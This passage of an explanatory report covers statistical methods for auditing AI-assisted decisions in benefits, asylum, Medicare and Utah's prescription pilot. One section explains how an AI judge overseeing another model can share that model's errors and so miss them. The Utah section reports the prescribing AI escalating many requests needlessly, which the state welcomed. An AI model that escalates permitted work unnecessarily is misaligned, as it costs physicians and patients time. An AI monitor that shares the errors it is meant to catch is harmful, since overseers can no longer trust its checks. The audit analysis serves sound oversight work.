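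Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* and extended it to other statistics. They point out that for a simple average it is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the agency draws the sample at random and nobody has tuned the judge on that sample's verdicts. If some decisions are more likely to be selected, the agency has to weight the differences, as it does defects. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, but the text-to-SQL audit showed that even expert-written reference answers can be faulty.

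Only the average difference is subject to chance. Each difference is 0 when the judge and the reviewer agree and 1 or −1 when they disagree, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average difference. They disagree on 1.6% of decisions, which gives

standard error = √((0.016 − 0.008²)/400) = 0.63 points

The same 400 reviews without the judge have a standard error of 0.70 points. Adding the judge is therefore worth about 90 extra reviews.

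When defects are rare, an AI judge can agree with reviewers almost always and still make the estimate less precise. A judge that passed every decision would agree with reviewers on 98% of them and add nothing to the estimate. If the judge in the table wrongly flagged 260 decisions instead of 120, it would still agree with reviewers on 97%, but the standard error would rise to 0.86 points.

The agency can make its estimate more precise by giving the judge's flags less weight. Only 57% of them are right, so each should count as 0.57 of a defect. Replacing f with 0.57 × f in both averages cuts the standard error to 0.52 points. Statisticians call this version, with its adjustable weight, PPI++. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *No Free Lunch* that if the weight is estimated from a small sample and the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the human ones, the result can be less precise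 than human reviews alone. Using the same reviews to set the weight and estimate the rate also introduces some bias and tends to make the interval too narrow. The agency can avoid the bias and the narrow interval by setting the weight from earlier months.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which the agency could use for human reviewers' error rates, also works for a judge. But Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples it is less precise than the difference correction. For the invented caseload, the methods compare like this:

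| Method | Standard error with 400 reviews | Equivalent random reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | 0.70 points | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction of the judge's rate | 0.78 points | about 320 |
| Judge's rate plus average difference | 0.63 points | about 490 |
| The same, with the judge's verdicts weighted by 0.57 | 0.52 points | about 720 |

An agency that uses the Rogan–Gladen correction might be able to reuse a judge's error rates when the mix of cases changes, but it should measure them again whenever the AI that recommends decisions changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that the corrected estimate stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, under an assumption about the judge that it calls mild and realistic. That assumption can fail when the model being judged changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one judge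 graded biology answers from two models. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. A comparison of two models that reused one set of error rates confidently picked the wrong model as the more accurate.

### How many human reviews a judge can save

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim's paper of May 2026, works out how many human reviews an organisation still needs. The judge grades N cases and people grade a random subsample. The saving depends on R², the share of the variation in human verdicts that the judge's verdicts can predict. Rearranging the paper's variance formula, the number of human reviews that matches the precision of n* reviews without a judge is

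n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

If R² is 0.70 and the AI judge grades 2,000 cases, an organisation needs 65 human reviews to match 200 without the judge. Having the judge grade more cases helps less and less, because the number of human reviews needed can't fall below 200 × (1 − R²), or 60. A weak judge reduces the number only slightly. If R² is 0.1 and the judge grades 400 cases, the organisation still needs 92 human reviews to match 100.

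In the invented caseload, R² is 0.45, so about 225 human reviews combined with the judge would match 400 human reviews alone. But the agency would have to estimate R² from a pilot. A pilot of 400 reviews contains only about eight defects, so the estimate could easily be 0.2 or 0.6. At 0.2, the formula gives about 320 reviews. Kim's results are calculations, and the paper recommends assuming a conservatively low R² when planning.

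Choi and colleagues, in the October 2026 paper cited earlier for its results on confidence bands, tested judges on real answers and found much smaller savings in human labels. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and each then judged the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to measure the judge's error rates with the number needed to check the answers directly, at the same precision. Using the judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on text questions and in none on questions with images.

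The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 31% fewer human labels than direct checking. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time but needed four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. After adding the cost of running the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. These figures still overstate the savings because they leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge's error rates.

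The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Choi and colleagues use human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, whereas Kim's method also uses the labels as direct evidence about the cases. Kim's method is the better choice for the agency, but the agency should still keep its full human sample until several months of results have shown how much the judge saves.

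The AI judge may be more useful for finding defects than for estimating how common they are. If reviewers checked all 280 flagged decisions and a random 120 of the rest, they would find about 160 defects instead of 8, and the standard error would be about 0.57 points. But the estimate of what the judge missed would be based only on those 120 files, which would contain no defects in about 61% of months.

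### Errors the judge shares with the AI

A judge can't object to a wrong recommendation if it makes the same mistake itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the invented caseload, the AI is wrong on 8% of claims and the judge on 1.6%. Both would be wrong on about 13 claims a month if their errors were independent, but on about 115 if the correlation were 0.3. On those claims, the judge would pass the AI's mistake if a caseworker had approved it, and would flag the correction if a caseworker had corrected it.

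A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and reported average correlations from about 0.25 to 0.42. Choosing the second model from a different family did little to reduce shared errors. When they read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the agency should choose its judge mainly for accuracy.

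Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Even a different kind of judge may not be independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to give verdicts, and the paper could not establish why.

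The difference correction still gives the right defect rate on average, because human reviewers decide the sampled cases for themselves. But the judge adds little precision when it misses the defects from a new fault. Suppose a fault adds 200 defects a month and the judge misses all of them. The true rate doubles to 4.0%, while the judge's own rate stays at 2.8%. The corrected estimate rises to 4.0% on average, with a standard error of 0.95 points, barely better than the 0.98 points without a judge. If people reviewed only the decisions the judge flagged, they would see no change.

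Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no human labels. The agency could ask both models whether a claimant's savings are above the limit and, separately, whether they are at or below it. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check can't detect a shared error if each model's two answers are consistent with each other.

### Setting a confidence threshold

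The agency may want to review recommendations above some confidence score less closely. To do that, it needs a score that distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. The invented AI is right on 92% of claims. If it reported 92% confidence every time, its score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims to check.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested one small language model, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. The model's scores for its own answers were off by only 7 points on average, as good as any method they tried. But the scores took only eight values across 10,705 answers and separated right from wrong answers little better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state was off by 22 points on average, yet it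 was the best at separating right from wrong answers. An organisation can rescale a score that ranks answers well, but rescaling can't improve a poor ranking.

The agency can avoid relying on the stated scores by measuring the defect rate in each confidence band, as described earlier. Suppose it reviews 100 random decisions from each band every month for three months:

| AI confidence | Decisions a month | Reviews | Defects | Observed rate | Upper 95% confidence bound |
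|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% or more | 2,500 | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% to under 98% | 2,000 | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Under 90% | 5,500 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The upper confidence bound is the highest defect rate compatible with the sample. Under a 2% tolerance, only the top band qualifies for lighter review. The middle band's observed rate is below 2%, but its true rate could be as high as 3.0%. Even if its true rate is 1.3%, the agency would need about 1,300 reviews before the bound typically fell below 2%.

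These rates apply only while caseworkers check every file fully. Suppose that in the top band's 300 files, caseworkers corrected four AI errors and missed one. Without their checks there would have been five defects, and the upper bound would be 3.5% instead of 1.6%. The agency should therefore try the lighter review on part of the band and sample the results before extending it. If the threshold is too high, however, caseworkers spend time fully checking recommendations that were right. A later section illustrates this problem with Utah's over-cautious escalations.

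### Testing the threshold on fresh cases

If the agency tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, its result will be too optimistic. Suppose it tests 20 bands with 300 reviews each and passes any band with no more than one defect. If every band has a true defect rate just above 2%, each has a 1.7% chance of passing, but there is a 28% chance that at least one will pass. The agency should therefore choose the threshold with one set of cases and test it on another. If it finds no defects in 149 new reviews from the chosen band, or no more than one in 300, it can put the rate below 2% with 95% confidence.

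Conformal risk control is a more formal way to choose the threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a general method, which the agency could apply to n past cases with settled answers. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong recommendations that the AI would have been allowed to decide alone, k. It then picks the lowest threshold for which

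(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target error rate. The added 1 allows for the next case being wrong. With 1,000 past cases and a target of 1%, the threshold can let through up to nine wrong recommendations. The chance that the next case is both accepted and wrong is then at most 1%, averaged over the sets of past cases that the agency might have drawn.

That 1% is a share of all cases, including those that go to a person. If the threshold accepts only a quarter of cases, up to about 4% of the accepted ones could be wrong. To hold the error rate among accepted cases to about 2%, the agency would need to set α at 0.5%.

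Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CRC-Router*, applied the method to chest X-rays, with a 5% target for each type of finding. They trained the system's risk score on one set of cases and chose the thresholds with another. The system accepted about 91% of predictions on average and sent the rest for further review. For infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, 3.5% of predictions were both accepted and wrong, compared with 21.9% if the system had accepted everything.

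If the AI is wrong too often, no threshold can make it safe without sending some cases to people. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the AI's error rate is μ and the target for accepted cases is α, the share that has to go to a person is at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

If an AI is wrong on 8% of claims, at least 6.1% of all claims must go to human review to bring the error rate among the rest down to 2%. Only a confidence score that ranked every wrong recommendation below every right one could achieve that minimum.

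The method's guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Kotte moved fixed thresholds from one dataset to another on which the models' error rate exceeded the target. The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting them as results came in failed just as often. A stricter monitor, which checked the outcome of every case, did not certify any of the 16.

A new version of the AI can cause the same problem, because it may assign 98% confidence to claims that the old version scored at 90%. After each model change, the agency should put every confidence band back under full review, choose the threshold again, and test it on fresh decisions before allowing lighter review.

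## How can a quality sample give false reassurance?

An organisation can draw its sample at random, weight it correctly and review it carefully, and still report a defect rate that is too low. Someone may have removed the worst cases before the draw. The people who report errors may lose money by finding them. Or the organisation may correct the defects in its sample and forget that the rest of the caseload remains uncorrected.

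### A trial without the worst summaries

The UK Home Office has tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers in two units used the tool during two eight-week trials in 2024, while a smaller group in the same units worked without it. Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They judged 9% to be inaccurate or incomplete, removed those summaries from the trial, and sent the claims through the usual process.

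Reviewers then checked a "dip-sample" of decisions from both groups. Similar shares of each group met the standard, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to the tool. In its key findings, the department wrote that its AI tools "did not appear to impact negatively or positively on decision quality", but it concluded without that caution that "The tool did not impact on decision quality".

Decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, but the Home Office does not state how many of those decisions the reviewers checked. Even checking all of them would have been a weak test. If 10% of decisions in both groups were wrong, the measured difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the tool could have raised the rate of wrong decisions by several points without the reviewers noticing.

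A larger sample would fix that problem, but it would not make up for the missing summaries. Suppose the benefits agency ran a trial in the same way, and specialists removed all 800 claims a month that the AI got wrong. Caseworkers would decide the other 9,200 and make 40 wrongful overrides, a defect rate of 0.4%. Once the agency stopped the screening, 160 escaped errors would return and raise the rate to 2.0%.

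The screening was a reasonable way to protect real claimants from an untested tool. The trial gives some evidence that sound summaries do no obvious harm, but it can't show what decision-makers do with flawed ones. The department warned that the trials were small and that it had not chosen the units to be representative, and it recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any rollout.

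### What the trial implies for live use

The tool went live on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the Home Office minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, answered a parliamentary question about error rates with the trial's 9% figure and added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had agreed the methods. The 9% is the trial's most relevant number for live use because specialists read every summary the tool produced, whereas the result for decision quality covers only the summaries they let through.

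Later checks may have found more faults than the trial did. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports a higher error rate in the Home Office's later spot checks and says experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed.

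If the department drew those 203 summaries at random, the true rate would be between about 17% and 28%, or two to three times the trial's 9%. But Illingworth notes that the department has published neither its marking form nor its sampling results, so outsiders can't tell whether the checkers picked doubtful summaries or used a stricter standard than the trial did. The criticism that only 0.3% of summaries were checked is weaker, because a few hundred random summaries are enough to measure the error rate, however many the tool produced.

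A flawed summary won't necessarily lead to a wrong decision. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim, and that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing that calls for the tool's suspension, objects that decision-makers don't have to verify the summary against the original material. Both statements could be true. The trial gives some reason for concern, because the test group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and some of the time saved may have come from reading them less closely.

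If 22% of live summaries were flawed and one in ten of those led to a wrong decision, the tool would cause errors in 2.2% of claims. The department could measure the real figure by drawing live claims at random, deciding them again from the transcript, and recording whether each summary was sound. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the department has promised to publish updated evaluations and that the borders inspector is considering an investigation.

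### When refusals earn money

In Medicare's WISeR programme, the companies that review treatment requests earn money by refusing them. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a company receives 25% of what Medicare typically spends on the refused treatment, after a discount for savings Medicare was already making. The company gets nothing if the provider resubmits the request within 120 days and it is approved. CMS also takes the payment back after a successful appeal.

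A quality score adjusts the company's pay. A score of 85% or more earns full pay, a score from 60% to 84% cuts it by 5%, and anything lower cuts it by 10%. Suppose a company earns the same amount for each of 1,000 refusals. A score below 60% would cost it the pay for 100 of them. It could more than recover the loss by refusing another 112 requests, rightly or wrongly, as long as nobody overturned those refusals.

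The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the programme's records in March 2026 and has been publishing them as CMS releases them. It argues that the payment method rewards denial and that a cut of 5–10% is a weak safeguard, and points out that AI recommendations often influence the people who review them. Two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

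CMS replies that it has other safeguards against wrongful refusals, including the clinician's review mentioned earlier. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company pays for each review but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists a high rate of inaccuracy as a ground for removal.

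These safeguards make the incentive weaker than the 5–10% suggests, but most of them depend on someone contesting the refusal. A patient who gives up never triggers a resubmission or an appeal. The clinician's review covers every refusal, but it is part of the company's own process, so it is first-line work under the three lines model. Only CMS's audit can show how many uncontested refusals were wrong.

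The audit's design therefore matters a lot, but CMS's public explanation of the payments doesn't describe it. The participant guide refers readers to a separate data reporting guide for the quality measures. According to EFF's list of the released records, that guide describes the audit process. EFF's account of the records includes counts of refusals and delays but no audited error rate.

Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies early that year. CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" and threatened to withhold another company's pay over a late online portal. So CMS was clearly watching the companies and was willing to go beyond the 10% cut. But Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that patients lost necessary care. A high refusal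 rate doesn't establish this either, since the programme deliberately covers treatments that CMS considers prone to waste.

A fairly small audit could settle much of this. If independent clinicians re-decided a random 200 of the 20,000 refusals and found 20 wrong, the true rate would be between about 7% and 15%, or roughly 1,300 to 3,000 wrongful refusals.

### Auditing only the refusals

An audit of refusals alone would miss wrongful approvals. About a month before the launch, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not fully working and that it would approve every request until the software was ready, according to records EFF obtained. The company wrote that "auto-affirming is the only path available" because CMS would not delay the start.

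It isn't clear how long, if at all, Innovaccer followed this plan. In slides for the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), the company reported that it began returning both approvals and refusals in its first phase, which started on 5 January. But an audit of refusals would find no errors at a company that approved everything, because there would be no refusals to check. The auditors would have to sample approvals as well to find the treatments that Medicare should not have covered.

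The programme's exemptions create a related gap. Under CMS's rules, a provider qualifies for exemption after making at least 10 requests in an assessment period with an approval rate of 90%. Its later requests don't go to the company for review, so a sample drawn from the company's decisions can't include them. A minimum chance of selection wouldn't help, because it applies only to decisions on the list.

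Ten requests are also too few to show that a provider is reliable. If only 80% of a provider's requests deserve approval, the provider still has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. Companies can set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* puts it at 80% for the first year.

Afterwards, the company can ask each exempt provider for the records behind at most 10 claims a year. Even if all 10 were sound, up to 26% of that provider's claims could fail the rules. The checks would be more useful if the company chose the claims at random and combined the results across providers. Ten claims from each of 50 exempt providers would make a sample of 500, enough to estimate the group's error rate.

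### When states grade their own errors

SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, used random sampling and still underestimated its error rate. Each state re-examines a random sample of its cases every month, and federal reviewers check some of those again. States with high error rates risked financial penalties, and for years states with low rates could earn bonuses.

In 2015, the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that this process understated the error rate. Auditors found that states had used private consultants or error review committees to argue errors away instead of reporting them. The department then published no national rate for the 2015 and 2016 fiscal years. The published rate was 3.66% of benefits for 2014 and 6.30% for 2017. States may also have become less accurate in those years, so the difference doesn't measure the size of the bias.

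The main fault was that only reported errors received extra scrutiny. A committee that works this way can remove some of those errors, but it never finds the ones that reviewers missed. The benefits agency risks the same bias, because its adjudicator re-examines only flagged files. In the earlier example, the agency allowed for missed defects by dividing the confirmed rate by the reviewers' sensitivity, but that correction works only if the adjudicator is impartial. If an adjudicator who reports to the head of operations dismissed a third of the real defects, the corrected estimate would fall from 2.0% to 1.3%, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate.

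### What repairs do to the estimate

Suppose the agency's reviewers find 8 defects in 400 random decisions, and the agency corrects all of them. The other 9,600 decisions still contain about 192 defects. The defect rate for the month has fallen from 2.0% to 1.92%.

Reviewers found defects in 2.0% of the sample of 400, but a manager could easily report a much lower rate. If the agency corrects those records and then counts again, it will find no defects. By the rule of three, that would seem to put the caseload's defect rate below 0.75%. The calculation is invalid because the agency has corrected only the sample. The rate to report is still 2.0%, because reviewers measured it before any corrections.

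Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of test questions with AI models for *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*. Automatic filters removed faulty questions, and three researchers then checked a stratified sample of 100 that had passed. By majority vote, they judged 94 usable (95% interval 87% to 98%), and Yao and colleagues removed the other six. They warn that the 6% defect rate describes the questions before this removal, and that measuring the rate in the released set would require a new sample.

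A rough estimate of the remaining faults is possible without a fresh sample. The released set has 429 questions, so it would have had 435 before the removal. The audit team had not checked 335 of those. If 6% of the unchecked questions were faulty, about 20 faulty questions remain, or 4.7% of the released set. A fresh sample would be safer, because this estimate assumes that the team caught every fault in the 100 questions it checked and that nothing else changed before release.

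Yao and colleagues also note that they never audited the questions the filters rejected, so their audit can't show how many good questions the filters discarded, just as an audit of approvals can't find wrongful refusals. They used the recurring faults to improve later rounds of construction, which should do more good than repairing questions one at a time. The benefits agency could likewise correct the affected claims, then find out why the AI misreads joint accounts and fix the cause.

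The agency then has to test the fix on different claims. If the supplier adjusts the AI until it gets the eight known defects right, re-running the same 400 claims will show only that it has learned those eight. A general improvement is much harder to show. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the overall defect rate from 2% to 1%, the agency would need about 2,300 random reviews before the fix and another 2,300 after it, nearly six months' work each time. It could get an answer much sooner by sampling only the kind of claim the fix was meant to improve.

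Repairs can distort the estimate even before the review begins. Suppose the second line sends operations its list of 400 sampled claims a week early so that staff can find the files. If caseworkers quietly correct five of the eight defects in those claims, reviewers will find three and report a defect rate of 0.75% instead of 2%. The corrections help those five claimants, but the agency loses its only measure of how often claims outside the sample are defective.

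### Tests for each problem

To test whether the sampling list has been filtered, the agency can start from a record that the second line doesn't control, such as the log of letters sent. If it picks 59 letters at random and finds all their decisions on the list, it can be 95% confident that the list omits fewer than 5% of decisions. If any are missing, it should review those decisions first, because whatever kept them off the list may also have made them wrong.

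In a trial, the agency should also log everything anyone removed or corrected between the AI's output and the caseworker's decision, and check whether the same removals and corrections will happen in live use. If not, the agency can plant copies of the removed cases in the caseworkers' queue, with the flawed output attached. The Home Office could do this with closed asylum claims and the 9% of summaries its specialists rejected.

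Rechecking the adjudicator's dismissals is a good test of independence. With the error rates assumed earlier, the adjudicator confirms about 77 defects a year from reviewers' flags and dismisses about 94 other flags as false alarms. Internal audit could draw 40 of the dismissed files at random, mix them with ordinary files, and have an outside reviewer decide them all without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the outside reviewer found real defects in 10 of the 40, about 24 of the year's dismissals were probably wrong, and counting them would raise the confirmed defect rate from 1.6% to 2.1%.

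When a contractor makes the decisions, the organisation that pays it should draw the sample itself, from both approvals and refusals, including refusals that nobody appealed. It should also calculate what the contractor gains from one more wrongful refusal after all likely penalties. If the contractor would still gain, a good quality score from its own reviewers provides very little reassurance.

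To keep repairs out of the estimate, the case system can save a copy of each sampled file when the sample is drawn, and reviewers can work from the copy. Comparing the copies with the live files a month later would show how many decisions someone changed before the review. After a fix, the agency should use a new seed to draw a new sample from decisions made since the change, and leave the old sample of 400 out of the comparison.

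## When do sample results justify expanding the AI's role?

If the benefits agency keeps finding few defects in its samples, somebody will propose expanding the AI's role. The evidence the agency needs depends on how the role would expand.

| Change | Example | What the agency needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| More cases of the same type | A second region starts using the AI | The defect rate there, and whether caseworkers still catch errors at the higher volume |
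| New case types | The AI starts drafting decisions on disability payments | How often the AI and the caseworkers go wrong on the new type |
| Lighter first-line review | Caseworkers stop reading every file behind a high-confidence recommendation | How often the AI is wrong before anyone corrects it |
| No change | The AI keeps its current role | Whether the monthly defect rate is steady |

The invented agency's 2.0% defect rate is the wrong figure to rely on when deciding whether to lighten review, because it depends on caseworkers' checks. The rate would rise to 8% if caseworkers approved everything unread. Before reducing review, the agency has to grade the AI's original recommendations as well as the final decisions.

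### A plan with a pass mark

Factory inspectors often decide whether to accept a batch by testing a sample and counting the defects. This method, called acceptance sampling, produces a pass or a fail instead of an estimate.

Suppose the agency reviews 300 random decisions and passes the process if it finds at most 2 defects. If the true defect rate is p, the chance of passing is the chance of finding 0, 1 or 2 defects:

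(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸

A graph of this chance against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table gives five points on the curve for this plan and five for each of two alternatives.

| True defect rate | 300 reviews, no defects allowed | 300 reviews, at most 2 | 525 reviews, at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% | 95% |
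| 1% | 5% | 42% | 57% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% | 5% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The middle plan fails a process with a 2% defect rate 94% of the time, but it also fails one with a 0.5% rate about one time in five. Allowing no defects protects claimants better but fails most good processes. To design a plan, the agency picks one defect rate that should nearly always pass and another that should nearly always fail, then finds the smallest sample that does both. If those rates are 0.5% and 2%, and "nearly always" means 95% of the time, it needs about 525 reviews. The earlier limit of five defects in a weekly sample of 100 passes a process with a 2% defect rate 98% of the time and one with a 10% rate 6% of the time.

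Acceptance sampling is new to AI work. In 2024, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues proposed it in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* as a way to check the labels that people give to training data. They observed that most projects inspect a subset of labels without justifying its size. Acceptance sampling required up to 50% fewer reviews than estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees. The blog post on AI-written code mentioned earlier applies acceptance sampling to software.

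However, a pass or fail result gives much less information about the defect rate, so the agency still needs its stratified sample to track that rate. The 300-review plan fails at the third defect, and an agency that stops reviewing there learns even less about the rate. Stopping early does save a lot of time on a bad process, because at a 5% defect rate the third defect turns up after about 60 reviews.

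### Repeated attempts

A supplier that fails a test in March can ask for another in April. If a process has a 2% defect rate and nothing changes between attempts, it has a 6% chance of passing each test and a 22% chance (1 − 0.94⁴) of passing at least one of four. With a 1% defect rate, the chance of passing at least one is 89%. An agency that reports only the successful test would claim much stronger evidence than it has.

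One remedy is to set the number of attempts in advance and make each one harder to pass. If the agency allows four attempts, each needs 404 reviews with at most 2 defects. A process with a 2% defect rate then has less than a 5% chance of passing at least one of them.

A sequential test is more flexible because the agency can look at the results after every review. The score starts at 1 and measures how much better the results fit a 0.5% defect rate than a 2% one. Each correct decision multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. Each defect multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or one quarter. The process passes when the score reaches 20.

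At a true defect rate of 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.98 × 0.995/0.98 + 0.02 × 0.25), so the score doesn't tend to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the agency continues. The chance is smaller at higher defect rates.

The freedom to keep looking costs extra reviews:

| Defects found | Reviews needed if the agency fixed the number in advance | Reviews needed with the sequential test |
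|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 198 |
| 1 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 313 | 382 |

Both columns give the number of reviews needed to show with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 2%. To build a confidence sequence, the kind of interval mentioned earlier, the agency runs such a test on every possible rate and keeps those the test has not yet ruled out.

The agency has to keep the same running score through bad months. Resetting it to 1 after disappointing results would amount to making repeated attempts. The agency does have to restart the score for a new version of the AI, because the old reviews were of a different system. Each restart brings another chance of passing by luck, so an agency that allows up to four versions can require a score of 80 instead of 20. Reaching 80 takes 289 reviews with no defects.

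### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah faces the same decision about Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The state signed the agreement in October 2025, and the system went live in January 2026. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI then checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. It either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the request to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot covers only people with chronic conditions whose treatment is stable.

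Part 3C of the agreement's Schedule B sets out three phases: full review before issue for the first 250 patients, full review after issue for the next 1,000, then monthly review of 5–10% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase will sample only 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all.

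The accounts of the 250 figure mentioned earlier may conflict partly because the state changed what it counts. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the whole pilot was going to move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines moves separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office still has to approve each move.

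The agreement also lists the measures for the first phase, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set no pass mark for either there.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, on the other 9%. A second physician then looked at the disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of these escalations over-cautious. For every 1,000 requests, this works out as:

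| AI's output | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician found it over-cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because second physicians saw only the disputed cases, so their reviews could only raise it. They might have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first physician accepted. The first physician's objections probably had some basis in the cases. If they had been random, second physicians would have sided with the AI in about 91% of the disputed cases, and the combined rate would have been 99%. They sided with it in only about two thirds.

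The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a better comparison. Physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But they judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a new side effect, neither physician would know, and their agreement would not reveal the mistake. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

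About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disputed cases as a "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

Without a pass mark, it is unclear whether these results are good enough. Legion, the other renewal company, needs more than 98% agreement in its first phase, which Doctronic would miss with either 91% or 97%. Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatment, needs 95%, according to *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (Lund, 2026). Doctronic would meet that threshold only with the 97% figure. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance which figure counts and how high it must be.

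When samples are small, some systems will also pass by chance even though their true performance falls short of the pass mark. Legion's first test covers 250 requests, so it allows up to four disagreements. A system that physicians disagree with 2% of the time has a 44% chance of passing, and one with a 4% disagreement rate has a 3% chance. Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients. If each patient has one prescription, a system with a 5% disagreement rate has a 62% chance of passing, and one with a 10% rate has a 6% chance.

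The over-cautious escalations also took up physicians' time in a state where most counties are short of primary care doctors. Of every 1,000 requests, 87 went to a physician who thought this unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the state described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, in a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

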